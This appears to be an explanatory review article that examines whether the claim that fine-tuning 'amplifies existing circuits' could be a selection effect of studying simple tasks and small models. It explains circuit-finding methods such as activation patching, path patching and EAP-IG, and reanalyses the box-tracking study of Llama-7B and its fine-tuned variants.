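# Task and model-scale selection in studies claiming that fine-tuning amplifies existing circuits

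## What the amplification claim says and how study selection could produce it

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset or towards a chosen reward. Since 2023, several studies in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside such models, have compared models before and after fine-tuning. Their conclusion, the amplification claim, is that fine-tuning improves a skill mainly by strengthening mechanisms that the base model already had or by using them more often.

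If fine-tuning in general amplifies existing circuits, then anyone who has catalogued a base model's mechanisms already knows most of what the fine-tuned model will contain. The claim doesn't support that inference for skills that pretraining didn't cover, or for the largest models with the longest training, if it holds only for the tasks and models that researchers found convenient to study.

### Base models, post-training and circuits

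Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to raise the probability of the better one relative to the other; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers and receives a reward for each, sometimes from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows one public model, Tulu-3, through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Many smaller experiments use only SFT, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

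Nearly all of these models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer as a stack of layers that share one channel, the residual stream. At each token position the stream holds a long list of numbers. Every layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

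$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have written to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head copies to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result, which lets it transform information and retrieve stored facts.

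Every component adds its output to the same stream, so any component can influence any later one. A model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections through which one component feeds another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. In the induction circuit, the standard small example, one head records at each position which token came just before, and a later head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Researchers look for circuits by altering components and measuring how the answer changes. The models of two to four billion parameters examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks to choose from.

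### Four outcomes under one name

The best-known statement of the claim is in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied how a model tracks which object is in which box and concluded that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works. Shortly before, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had asked whether fine-tuning produces entirely novel capabilities or modulates existing ones. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, later treated the claim as background. Its survey of related work says that fine-tuning "often" strengthens existing circuits, without limiting this to particular tasks or models.

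A choice between two options is too coarse for the results, because at least four different things can happen to a circuit.

In the simplest sense, amplification means that the same components have a stronger effect after fine-tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the heads that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model have an average effect of 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. This slightly overstates the increase, because the ten were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. Across all the early heads the fitted slope is 1.33, so the typical increase is closer to a third than to a doubling.

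Fine-tuning can also add components to a circuit. The box-tracking circuit that Prakash's group found had 72 heads in the base model and 175 in the versions trained on arithmetic. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) reports both growth and strengthening in GPT-2 small, and defines "Circuit Amplification" to include both because the new heads copied what the old ones did. The definition is reasonable, but readers who see only the word "amplification" will not guess that the circuit gained heads.

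Fine-tuning can also leave roughly the same nodes in place but change the edges between them. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for arithmetic tasks, where edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and calls the result a new circuit. Edge changes alone are hard to interpret because they can occur without training. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small gains input edges when only the form of the prompt changes.

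The last possibility is a new mechanism, meaning a computation that the fine-tuned behaviour needs and that the base model did not carry out on any input tested. Only this outcome contradicts the amplification claim outright. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) claims to find a new mechanism in Mistral-7B, where the circuit that its method predicts for the fine-tuned model has more intermediate nodes than the base circuit. But added components would also appear as extra nodes, so a node count cannot distinguish the two possibilities. Distinguishing them requires finding out what the extra nodes compute.

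The converse mistake is to treat an overlap of components as proof of reuse. When Li and Subramani disabled the circuit for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they disabled the circuits for other tasks. With a second method of finding the circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Whole heads and MLP blocks serve many tasks at once, so we should expect some overlap before and after fine-tuning whatever the training did. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained models to follow evidence in the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact, and found that seven or eight of the eight most important heads stayed the same. A comparable control task, recall of facts from memory, shared none of the eight, which makes the overlap some evidence of reuse. However, "pre-existing" in their paper means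 present in an instruction-tuned starting model, so an earlier stage of post-training may have built the machinery.

### Choices that could tilt the evidence

Five choices could make the amplification claim a selection effect, meaning a result that reflects which tasks or models researchers studied rather than fine-tuning in general.

Selection is most visible in the form of the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "Streetlight Interpretability" for the habit of studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse. A typical example is one sentence with a one-word answer. Such tasks leave out most of what developers fine-tune models to do.

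The result also depends on the kind of behaviour being trained. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of four to eight billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. They then had the original model write answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, which stores the keys and values of the tokens already processed. Conventions such as always replying in German mostly carried over to the original model, and dispositions largely did too. For one model trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 7.2% in the fine-tuned version, zero in the original and 4.8% in the original using the fine-tuned model's cache. Capabilities such as extracting records or parsing sentences into a formal structure mostly did not carry over. Loos and Eberle suggest that where the behaviour does transfer, fine-tuning may be activating something the original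 model could already express. The failure of capabilities to transfer doesn't show that they rest on new mechanisms, because a strengthened old circuit would also be in the fine-tuned weights, which the original model lacks. Still, a researcher who studied only conventions would find activation in nearly every task.

Critics have most strongly challenged the choice of base accuracy, which is how well the base model does the task before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues object that earlier studies used tasks the models had already mastered, such as a name-matching task on which GPT-2 scores around 98%. A model that accurate already has a working circuit, so fine-tuning can add almost nothing to it. Base accuracy is easy to confuse with pretraining coverage, a separate variable that measures how often a skill or its parts appeared in the pretraining data.

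Model size may matter even when the parts of a mechanism stay the same. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures two influences on how a model labels items after seeing a few labelled examples: the labels in the examples and the ordinary meanings of the label words. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the two are about equal, at 1.07 and 1.10 on the paper's scale. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the examples have the stronger influence, at 3.90 to 2.85. When the labels contradict their ordinary meanings, the small model therefore has no clear preference, while the large one follows the examples. There is also some evidence of similarity across models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that developmental milestones were highly correlated across models, with small differences in timing.

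The remaining choice is the amount and kind of training. A run that barely changes behaviour cannot reveal a new mechanism, because it produces little new behaviour for a mechanism to explain. Gupta and Gupta compared nine recipes from one starting model. On their main test, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the evidence by about 9 percentage points, while the two RL recipes that they repeated with several random seeds gained less than 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Finding an intact circuit after those RL runs is therefore weak evidence about how RL affects circuits. Training with an unusual objective can give mixed results. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models converted from writing left to right to filling in blanks anywhere in a text. The converted models kept their inherited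 circuits on tasks that suit left-to-right processing, but shifted computation towards earlier layers on tasks that need the whole text at once.

### Why base accuracy is not coverage

Base accuracy, which is a test score, often serves as a proxy for coverage, which is a property of the training data, because the two tend to rise together. But a model can score well on a task that its training data covers poorly, or score badly on one that the data covers well.

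A model can fail at a familiar task because the question comes in an unfamiliar format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin gave multiple-choice questions to six base models in chat format, the layout of user and assistant turns that post-training introduces, and four of the six answered barely any correctly. In plain text, the same models answered enough correctly to be studied. After fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, one of the base models got roughly half the questions right in chat format. That is far too few examples to teach the facts that the questions test, so the model already had the knowledge and had scored low because of the format.

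A model can also have part of the mechanism for a task without being able to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues tested base models on arithmetic and found very low accuracy, but the circuits they extracted reproduced most of the models' behaviour. These circuits were also more stable under perturbations of the data than circuits from a model with random weights. This is at least a hint that pretraining had left something for fine-tuning to work with.

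A model can also reach high accuracy without the skill by using a shortcut. In one of the artificial tasks that Jain and colleagues built, the model must count a certain letter in a string, but in the training strings that count always differs by a fixed amount from the count of another letter. A model that can count only the other letter scores perfectly on these strings by adding the fixed amount, but fails on strings where the difference changes.

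The amplification claim depends on whether pretraining covered the skill, because that determines whether the base model had anything to amplify. Moving from tasks with 98% base accuracy to tasks with 5% answers part of the criticism, since fine-tuning then has much more room to improve performance, but pretraining may still have covered the skill. Coverage is much harder to measure than accuracy. Jain and colleagues turned to artificial data partly because it is unclear what real language models have seen or can do, and in artificial data an experimenter can set the frequency of a skill directly. They also thought it unlikely that a model pretrained on web-scale text would lack every capability relevant to a new task. If they are right, wholly uncovered skills are rare, and leaving them out of studies is a smaller problem than critics suppose.

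### An invented example

The following example uses made-up numbers to show how much difference selection could make. Suppose that fine-tuning can improve 100 skills, and that pretraining covered 80 of them. Suppose also that reuse of existing circuits explains 95% of the improvement on covered skills and 30% on uncovered ones, and that each skill has equal weight.

| Skills in the sample | Calculation | Share explained by reuse |
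|---|---|---|
| Covered skills only | 1.0 × 95% | 95% |
| All 100 skills | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% | 82% |
| Half covered, half uncovered | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% | 62.5% |

A study that samples only covered skills reports 95%, when the true figure for the whole set is 82%. Ten studies of the same kind would not correct the error, because each would be 13 points too high. The bottom row represents a developer whose training mix is half uncovered skills. The correct figure for that developer is 62.5%, so even a perfectly representative survey of the 100 skills would overstate how much of the improvement came from reuse.

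Real studies have no single measure of the "share explained by reuse", and the figure can depend heavily on the method. Gupta and Gupta also tried to reproduce the improvement from the DPO training that left at least seven of the eight top heads in place. Instead of training the starting model, they strengthened a direction in its activity that they had identified beforehand. This recovered 35% of the gain when side effects were kept within their limits. Subtracting the same direction from the trained model removed most of the gain. A paper could report either nearly complete reuse or about a third from the same experiment.

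The example shows how selection could mislead, but it is not evidence that it has. The 13-point error comes entirely from the assumed gap between 95% and 30%. If reuse explained as much of the improvement on uncovered skills as on covered ones, all three samples would give the same answer. A study limited to covered skills cannot test whether that is the case.

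## Why circuit-finding methods favour short tasks and small models

Researchers who study fine-tuning choose short tasks and small models partly because of their tools. The standard methods for finding a circuit compare two nearly identical prompts and measure how the model's preference for one token changes between them. These methods work best on short prompts with one-token answers, and the exact version takes far more compute as models grow.

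### Patching, step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Their name-matching task gives the model text such as "When Anna and Tom arrived at the park, Tom handed a ball to", which it should continue with "Anna".

Every prompt needs a corrupted partner, which has the same grammar but lacks the information that determines the answer. For this task, the partner can use three unrelated names, as in "When Lucy and Mark arrived at the park, Paul handed a ball to", where no name is clearly right. The researcher also needs a metric, usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom".

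In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and stores every component's output. They then run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops sharply, that component carried information the answer depended on.

Overwriting a component's output everywhere doesn't show which later components used it, since all of them can read it. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced, overwrites the output only along chosen routes, for example from one head to the final prediction without passing through any other head. The researcher first finds the heads that affect the prediction directly, then the heads that feed those, working backwards through the model. However, an intervention can change the circuit under study. In GPT-2 small, some heads copied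 the name to the output only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally did so.

### A faster estimate

Patching every edge separately takes many runs of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because each head has three inputs (for its query, its key and the content it copies), and each input receives an edge from every component in earlier layers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, say that exact scores require two forward passes (runs of the model) per edge per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that comes to about 65 million runs.

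The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, while Qwen3-4B has 1,188. Counted the same way, Qwen3-4B has about two million edges, so the same experiment would take about four billion runs, each of a much larger model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would alter another. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many edges the model has. But it measures the gradient only at the clean prompt, where the gradient can be close to zero even when swapping in the corrupted output would change the answer greatly.

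Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. They call the result edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and many later studies of fine-tuning use it. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$s(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial i_v}.$$

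Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $x$ and $x'$ are those prompts as lists of token vectors. The input to $v$ is $i_v$, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the model favours the right answer more strongly. The first bracket measures how much the output of $u$ differs between the prompts. The rest measures how strongly the loss responds to the input of $v$, averaged over $m$ blends of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$.

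The researcher then assembles a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and tests it by corrupting every edge outside it. If $b$ is the whole model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ its score on corrupted prompts and $c$ the circuit's score, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

On name-matching, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scored 3.20 would have a faithfulness of (3.20 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or 0.84. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. Some studies use a simpler ratio. Prakash and colleagues, for example, divide the circuit's accuracy by the full model's.

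EAP-IG usually produces faithful circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), its circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.90 with 5% of the edges, while 17 of 59 circuits from plain EAP fell below 0.3. But EAP-IG only approximates exact patching. When Hanna and colleagues scored edges by logit difference on name-matching in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of their EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while that of circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

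Testing a circuit is slow too. When Hanna and colleagues moved up to models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, they tested faithfulness on only 100 examples per task and skipped exact patching, so they could not check their estimates of patching effects against the exact values at those sizes. Researchers can study larger models by narrowing the search. Prakash and colleagues used path patching on a model with seven billion parameters, but searched only its attention heads, with 300 prompts.

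### What a task has to supply

The EAP-IG formula blends the two prompts token by token, so both must have the same number of tokens. Patching at a position makes sense only if that position plays the same role in both prompts. The tasks therefore use single-token names and objects in sentences built from templates.

The answer should be a single token, or a small set of tokens, whose score the researcher can measure. The base model should also get it right at least some of the time. If its output hardly changes between clean and corrupted prompts, $b$ and $b'$ are almost equal and the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 small could manage and left out several that were too hard for it. For a task that asks for the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds, they also dropped prompts on which the model showed little or no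 preference for the right answer.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an analysis of GPT-2 small's mistakes, gives much the same reasons for choosing name-matching. The answer is one token, success is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the model's 79.7% accuracy provides both correct and incorrect answers. The paper also cites the existing research on the circuit. This reinforces the other reasons, because a task that was convenient once becomes the standard comparison for later work.

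Researchers usually choose tasks that the base model already does well, but circuit-finding methods don't strictly require this, as the arithmetic circuits of Wang and colleagues show. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches its own model, whether or not the model is right. If the model fails at the task, a faithful circuit may only explain how the model arrives at wrong answers.

Circuit-finding methods suit long generated reasoning much less well. If a researcher changes one number in a maths problem, the model will write a different solution, usually of a different length, and the two runs soon stop lining up position by position. No single token captures success, since many solutions reach the right answer and some recover from a wrong step. The gradient in EAP-IG also can't pass through the step where the model picks a token, so it can't trace how an early choice of wording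 affected the result. Tool use adds text from outside the model, such as search results or program output, which varies with the model's requests.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by holding a finished transcript fixed and studying how the model predicts one token in it. The resulting circuit explains that prediction given the preceding text, but not why the model wrote that text, which may be what reinforcement learning changed.

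### Why overlap can mislead

Once a study has a circuit for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model, it usually reports how much they overlap. The standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Researchers can apply it to nodes or edges, and the two choices can give opposite impressions. For example, two hypothetical circuits might each have 20 nodes and 60 edges.

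| | Circuit A | Circuit B | In both | In either | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Edges | 60 | 60 | 15 | 105 | 0.14 |

A paper would conclude that fine-tuning had kept the circuit if it reported nodes, but that fine-tuning had rewired the circuit if it reported edges. Hanna and colleagues saw the same contrast between tasks in a single model. Node overlap was about 0.25 or more for every pair of tasks, but edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

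Large circuits also overlap by chance. If two circuits each contain a fraction $p$ of a model's nodes, chosen at random, their expected Jaccard index is roughly $p/(2-p)$. That is 0.05 when each contains a tenth of the nodes, 0.33 for half and 0.67 for four fifths. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested whether each overlap was larger than random selection would produce. Their test treats every node as equally likely to appear in a circuit, but some nodes may be useful for almost anything the model does.

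Overlap well above chance does not establish that two circuits do the same thing. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. In a more extreme case, a plain EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the known name-matching circuit but had a faithfulness of zero.

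Low overlap can be just as misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which automates patching, on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits had an edge overlap of 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest. Yet with either method, a circuit found on one band of inputs worked almost as well on the other bands. This is another reason not to interpret changed edges as a new mechanism.

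### A test of consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the best available measure of these problems in modern models. Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's own circuit did little more damage than disabling another task's. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name-matching, reading an object's colour from a short passage, easy school science questions, and hard ones. All five models scored 100% on name-matching and at least 98% on colours. Most did worst on Boolean logic, with scores of 57% to 88%, where guessing would give about 50%.

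Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradient travels back through the model.

The circuits were consistent from one prompt to the next. In the median case, the task circuit covered 88.6% of an individual prompt's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. They also mattered to the answer. On 200 held-out prompts per task, Li and Subramani set the circuit's outputs to zero, then did the same to a random set of outside components with equal numbers of heads and MLP blocks. They defined necessity as

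$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

This averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

However, the circuits were not specific, because different tasks used largely the same components. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas the two methods' circuits for the same task and model had an index of only 0.23. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception, because disabling the components it did not share with the task under comparison removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

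Circuits in the two Gemma models can overlap heavily by chance. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits have about two dozen components, over 90% of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 blocks would share 18 or 19, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.73. Li and Subramani report overlaps between tasks of 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma models, so many of them are no higher than chance would produce with this mix of components.

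The results for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks were nearly the opposite. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's neurons under EAP-IG, and by 26.8 points more under RelP. But the neurons varied so much between prompts that the task circuit covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

Li and Subramani's results bear directly on studies that compare circuits before and after fine-tuning, although they did not make that comparison themselves. If a study finds a node overlap of 0.6 between a task's circuits in the base and tuned models, this is weak evidence that the task's mechanism survived, because two unrelated tasks in one unchanged model overlap almost as much. Beating a random circuit is not enough either, because components that every task needs will also do that. The study has to show that the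 overlap exceeds what different tasks share, or find out what the shared components do. Neuron-level comparisons carry the opposite risk, because circuits that already differ between two prompts will look new after any training at all. Most of the fine-tuning studies work with heads and MLP blocks, where the method is biased towards finding that the old circuit is still there.

As Li and Subramani acknowledge, these problems may fade in larger models, which might have room for more specialised components. They tested no models above four billion parameters and no tasks that involved several steps or text generation.

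### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

A comparison of base and fine-tuned circuits should hold the prompts, the search method and the replacement for disabled components fixed across both models. The choice of replacement matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks the procedure for disabling components into six choices, and no two of the earlier studies it tabulates made all six the same way. A convincing comparison also needs four other controls.

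- Random circuits of equal size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, show how much overlap or accuracy a study would get for nothing. Prakash and colleagues tested ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position, and these had almost no accuracy.
- A fresh search in the fine-tuned model shows what training added. Running the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model can show that the old parts still work, but cannot reveal new ones. Prakash and colleagues learned that the box-tracking circuit had gained heads only because they searched again.
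- Repeated samples of prompts show how much two circuits differ when no training separates them. Méloux and colleagues redrew their data 100 times and found that small changes to the prompts or settings gave very different circuits. The wording of the prompts matters as well. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small's circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no edges in common between the groups.
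- A model fine-tuned for as long on something unrelated shows how much any training shifts a circuit. Without it, a study cannot tell changes that improved the task from changes that would have happened anyway.

The last control takes care to set up because training on one subject can improve performance on another. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied got better at tracking objects in boxes after training on arithmetic. A researcher therefore has to check that training did not change the control model's score on the task.

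## Entity tracking and name-matching: tasks the base model could already do

Two early studies that did much to establish the amplification claim used tasks the base model could already do. Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks objects in boxes, and Chhabra and colleagues studied name-matching in GPT-2 small. Llama-7B named the right object in 66% of prompts, compared with 14% for guessing among the boxes, and GPT-2 small almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Both studies are therefore good evidence of what fine-tuning does to a working circuit, but much weaker evidence of how a model acquires a skill it lacks.

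### The box-tracking circuit

Entity tracking is the ability to follow what a text says about each person or thing in it. In the original version of the box test, as described in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), a prompt gives the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that change them. The model must then state each box's final contents.

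Prakash and colleagues kept the seven boxes but removed the operations. Their prompts list where each object is, as in "The coin is in Box F, the lamp is in Box Q", and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Every object is a single token and every box has a random letter. The list puts each object before its box, but the final phrase puts the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same text earlier in the prompt and copying what came next.

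The study compared Llama-7B, the base model, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on synthetic arithmetic problems, and FLoat-7B had the same arithmetic training without LoRA, so all its weights could change.

Path patching produced 90 candidate heads in Llama-7B. Pruning the heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance left 72, in four groups. Information passes through them in this order:

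- Five structure readers act at the earlier mention of the box and attend mostly to the statement it belongs to.
- Twenty position detectors act at the box's letter in the question and pick up where in the list the right statement is.
- Seven position transmitters carry that position to the last token of the prompt.
- Forty value fetchers, also at the last token, use the position to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer.

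The model mainly tracks an object by its place in the list. The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
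| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Vicuna-7B did no better than the base model. With 500 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a one-point difference is within sampling error. Its results show that fine-tuning can leave a circuit unchanged, but there was no improvement to explain. All the evidence about improvement comes from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which share a base model and a training set.

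In those two models, the accuracy of the original 72-head circuit rose from 0.66 to 0.73 in one and 0.72 in the other, roughly two fifths of the full model's 16-point gain. The rest of the gain required heads outside that circuit.

### Two tests of "same mechanism, enhanced"

The same heads could have different functions after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues checked this with desiderata-based component masking, which finds the heads that carry a given kind of information. The method uses pairs of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

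In an invented example, the original prompt has a lamp in Box A, a coin in Box B and a rope in Box C, and the question is about Box A. The alternate prompt has a fork in Box C, a shoe in Box K and a bell in Box B, and the question is about Box B. Suppose we copy the output of some heads from the alternate run into the original run. If those heads carry the object itself, the model should answer "bell". If they carry the box's letter, it should answer "coin", which is in Box B in the original prompt. If they carry the position, it should answer "rope", the third item in the original prompt, because Box B comes third in the alternate prompt.

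The researchers used a separate set of prompts for each hypothesis. For each group of heads, they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches that selects which heads to copy. Training rewarded masks that produced the predicted answer and penalised those that selected many heads. All 40 value fetchers carried the object. The masks selected 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors as carrying position. None of the tests gave a clear result for the structure readers, so their name is based only on where they attend.

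Copying the same heads' outputs in the fine-tuned models showed that the value fetchers still carried the object, more reliably than in the base model, and that the detectors and transmitters still carried position. This test is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning preserved the mechanism, because it examines what the heads do as well as which heads matter.

In a second test, Prakash and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement. They introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between two models given the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching copies them between two prompts in the same model. They pasted the outputs of the value fetchers in Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B, and that alone raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Pasting in the outputs of the position transmitters also raised its accuracy well above normal.

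The remaining layers of Llama-7B could use the outputs of the fine-tuned heads, which suggests that the base and fine-tuned models still represent objects and positions in much the same way. A mechanism that fine-tuning built from scratch could have used a different format.

The test gives less evidence about which step improved. The value fetchers come last, so their output reflects any improvement earlier in the circuit. If fine-tuning had improved only the position information, pasting in the value fetchers' output would still have produced the right object. The researchers also chose the heads to paste from the larger circuits they had found in the fine-tuned models, so the test mixes old heads that got stronger with heads that joined later. The researchers suspected that both contributed.

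### Two readings of the 175 heads

Those larger circuits came from repeating the search in each arithmetic-tuned model. Each contained 175 heads, counting a head once for each group it belongs to. The two circuits are similar, so the table shows only Goat-7B's.

| Group | Llama-7B circuit | Goat-7B circuit | In both | Goat-7B heads selected by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 56 |
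| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 15 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | None |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 89 |

The researchers describe the new circuit as approximately a superset of the old one. Three quarters of the old heads reappear in the same group. Five of the 13 missing value fetchers are among Goat-7B's position transmitters, but four of those five are still value fetchers in FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same data. The boundary between the groups is probably not sharp, so the different grouping in Goat-7B is poor evidence that those heads changed roles.

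Later authors have described this result differently. Chhabra and colleagues cite it for the finding that fine-tuning enhances underlying mechanisms, while Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, cite it as an example of fine-tuning creating additional circuits. Wang and colleagues take an intermediate position in their study of arithmetic, describing circuits that "only add some additional components". In the abstract on the conference website, Prakash and colleagues write that the models use "the same circuit", but in the paper's abstract they write "primarily the same circuit".

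The disagreement can survive because common measures don't settle it. Nuti and colleagues wanted to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. They give the same residual stream $x_\ell$ to layer $\ell$ of the fine-tuned model and to layer $\ell$ of the base model, and count the difference as the contribution of fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{FTC}_\ell = f_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x_\ell) - f_\ell^{\text{base}}(x_\ell).$$

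The difference is $a$ whether an existing head goes from writing $a$ to writing $2a$ or stays unchanged while a new head writes $a$. Nuti and colleagues use additional circuits only to motivate the formula, which holds in both cases.

The head count doesn't settle the question either, partly because it depends on how many candidate heads the researchers chose to start from. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off. The search started from 90 candidates in Llama-7B and 200 in each of the arithmetic-tuned models. Starting from more candidates in Llama-7B might have produced a larger base circuit, so the counts don't show that fine-tuning made the circuit 2.4 times as large.

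Some of the "added" heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat-7B's 175 heads in the untuned Llama-7B, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both the 72-head circuit and the full model. They attribute the higher accuracy to the test disabling heads in Llama-7B that suppress the right answer. But the 72-head test also disables most of the model, so the extra 11 points must come largely from the additional heads. FLoat-7B's circuit gave only 0.69 in Llama-7B, within sampling error of 0.66, so this may not hold for every set of added heads.

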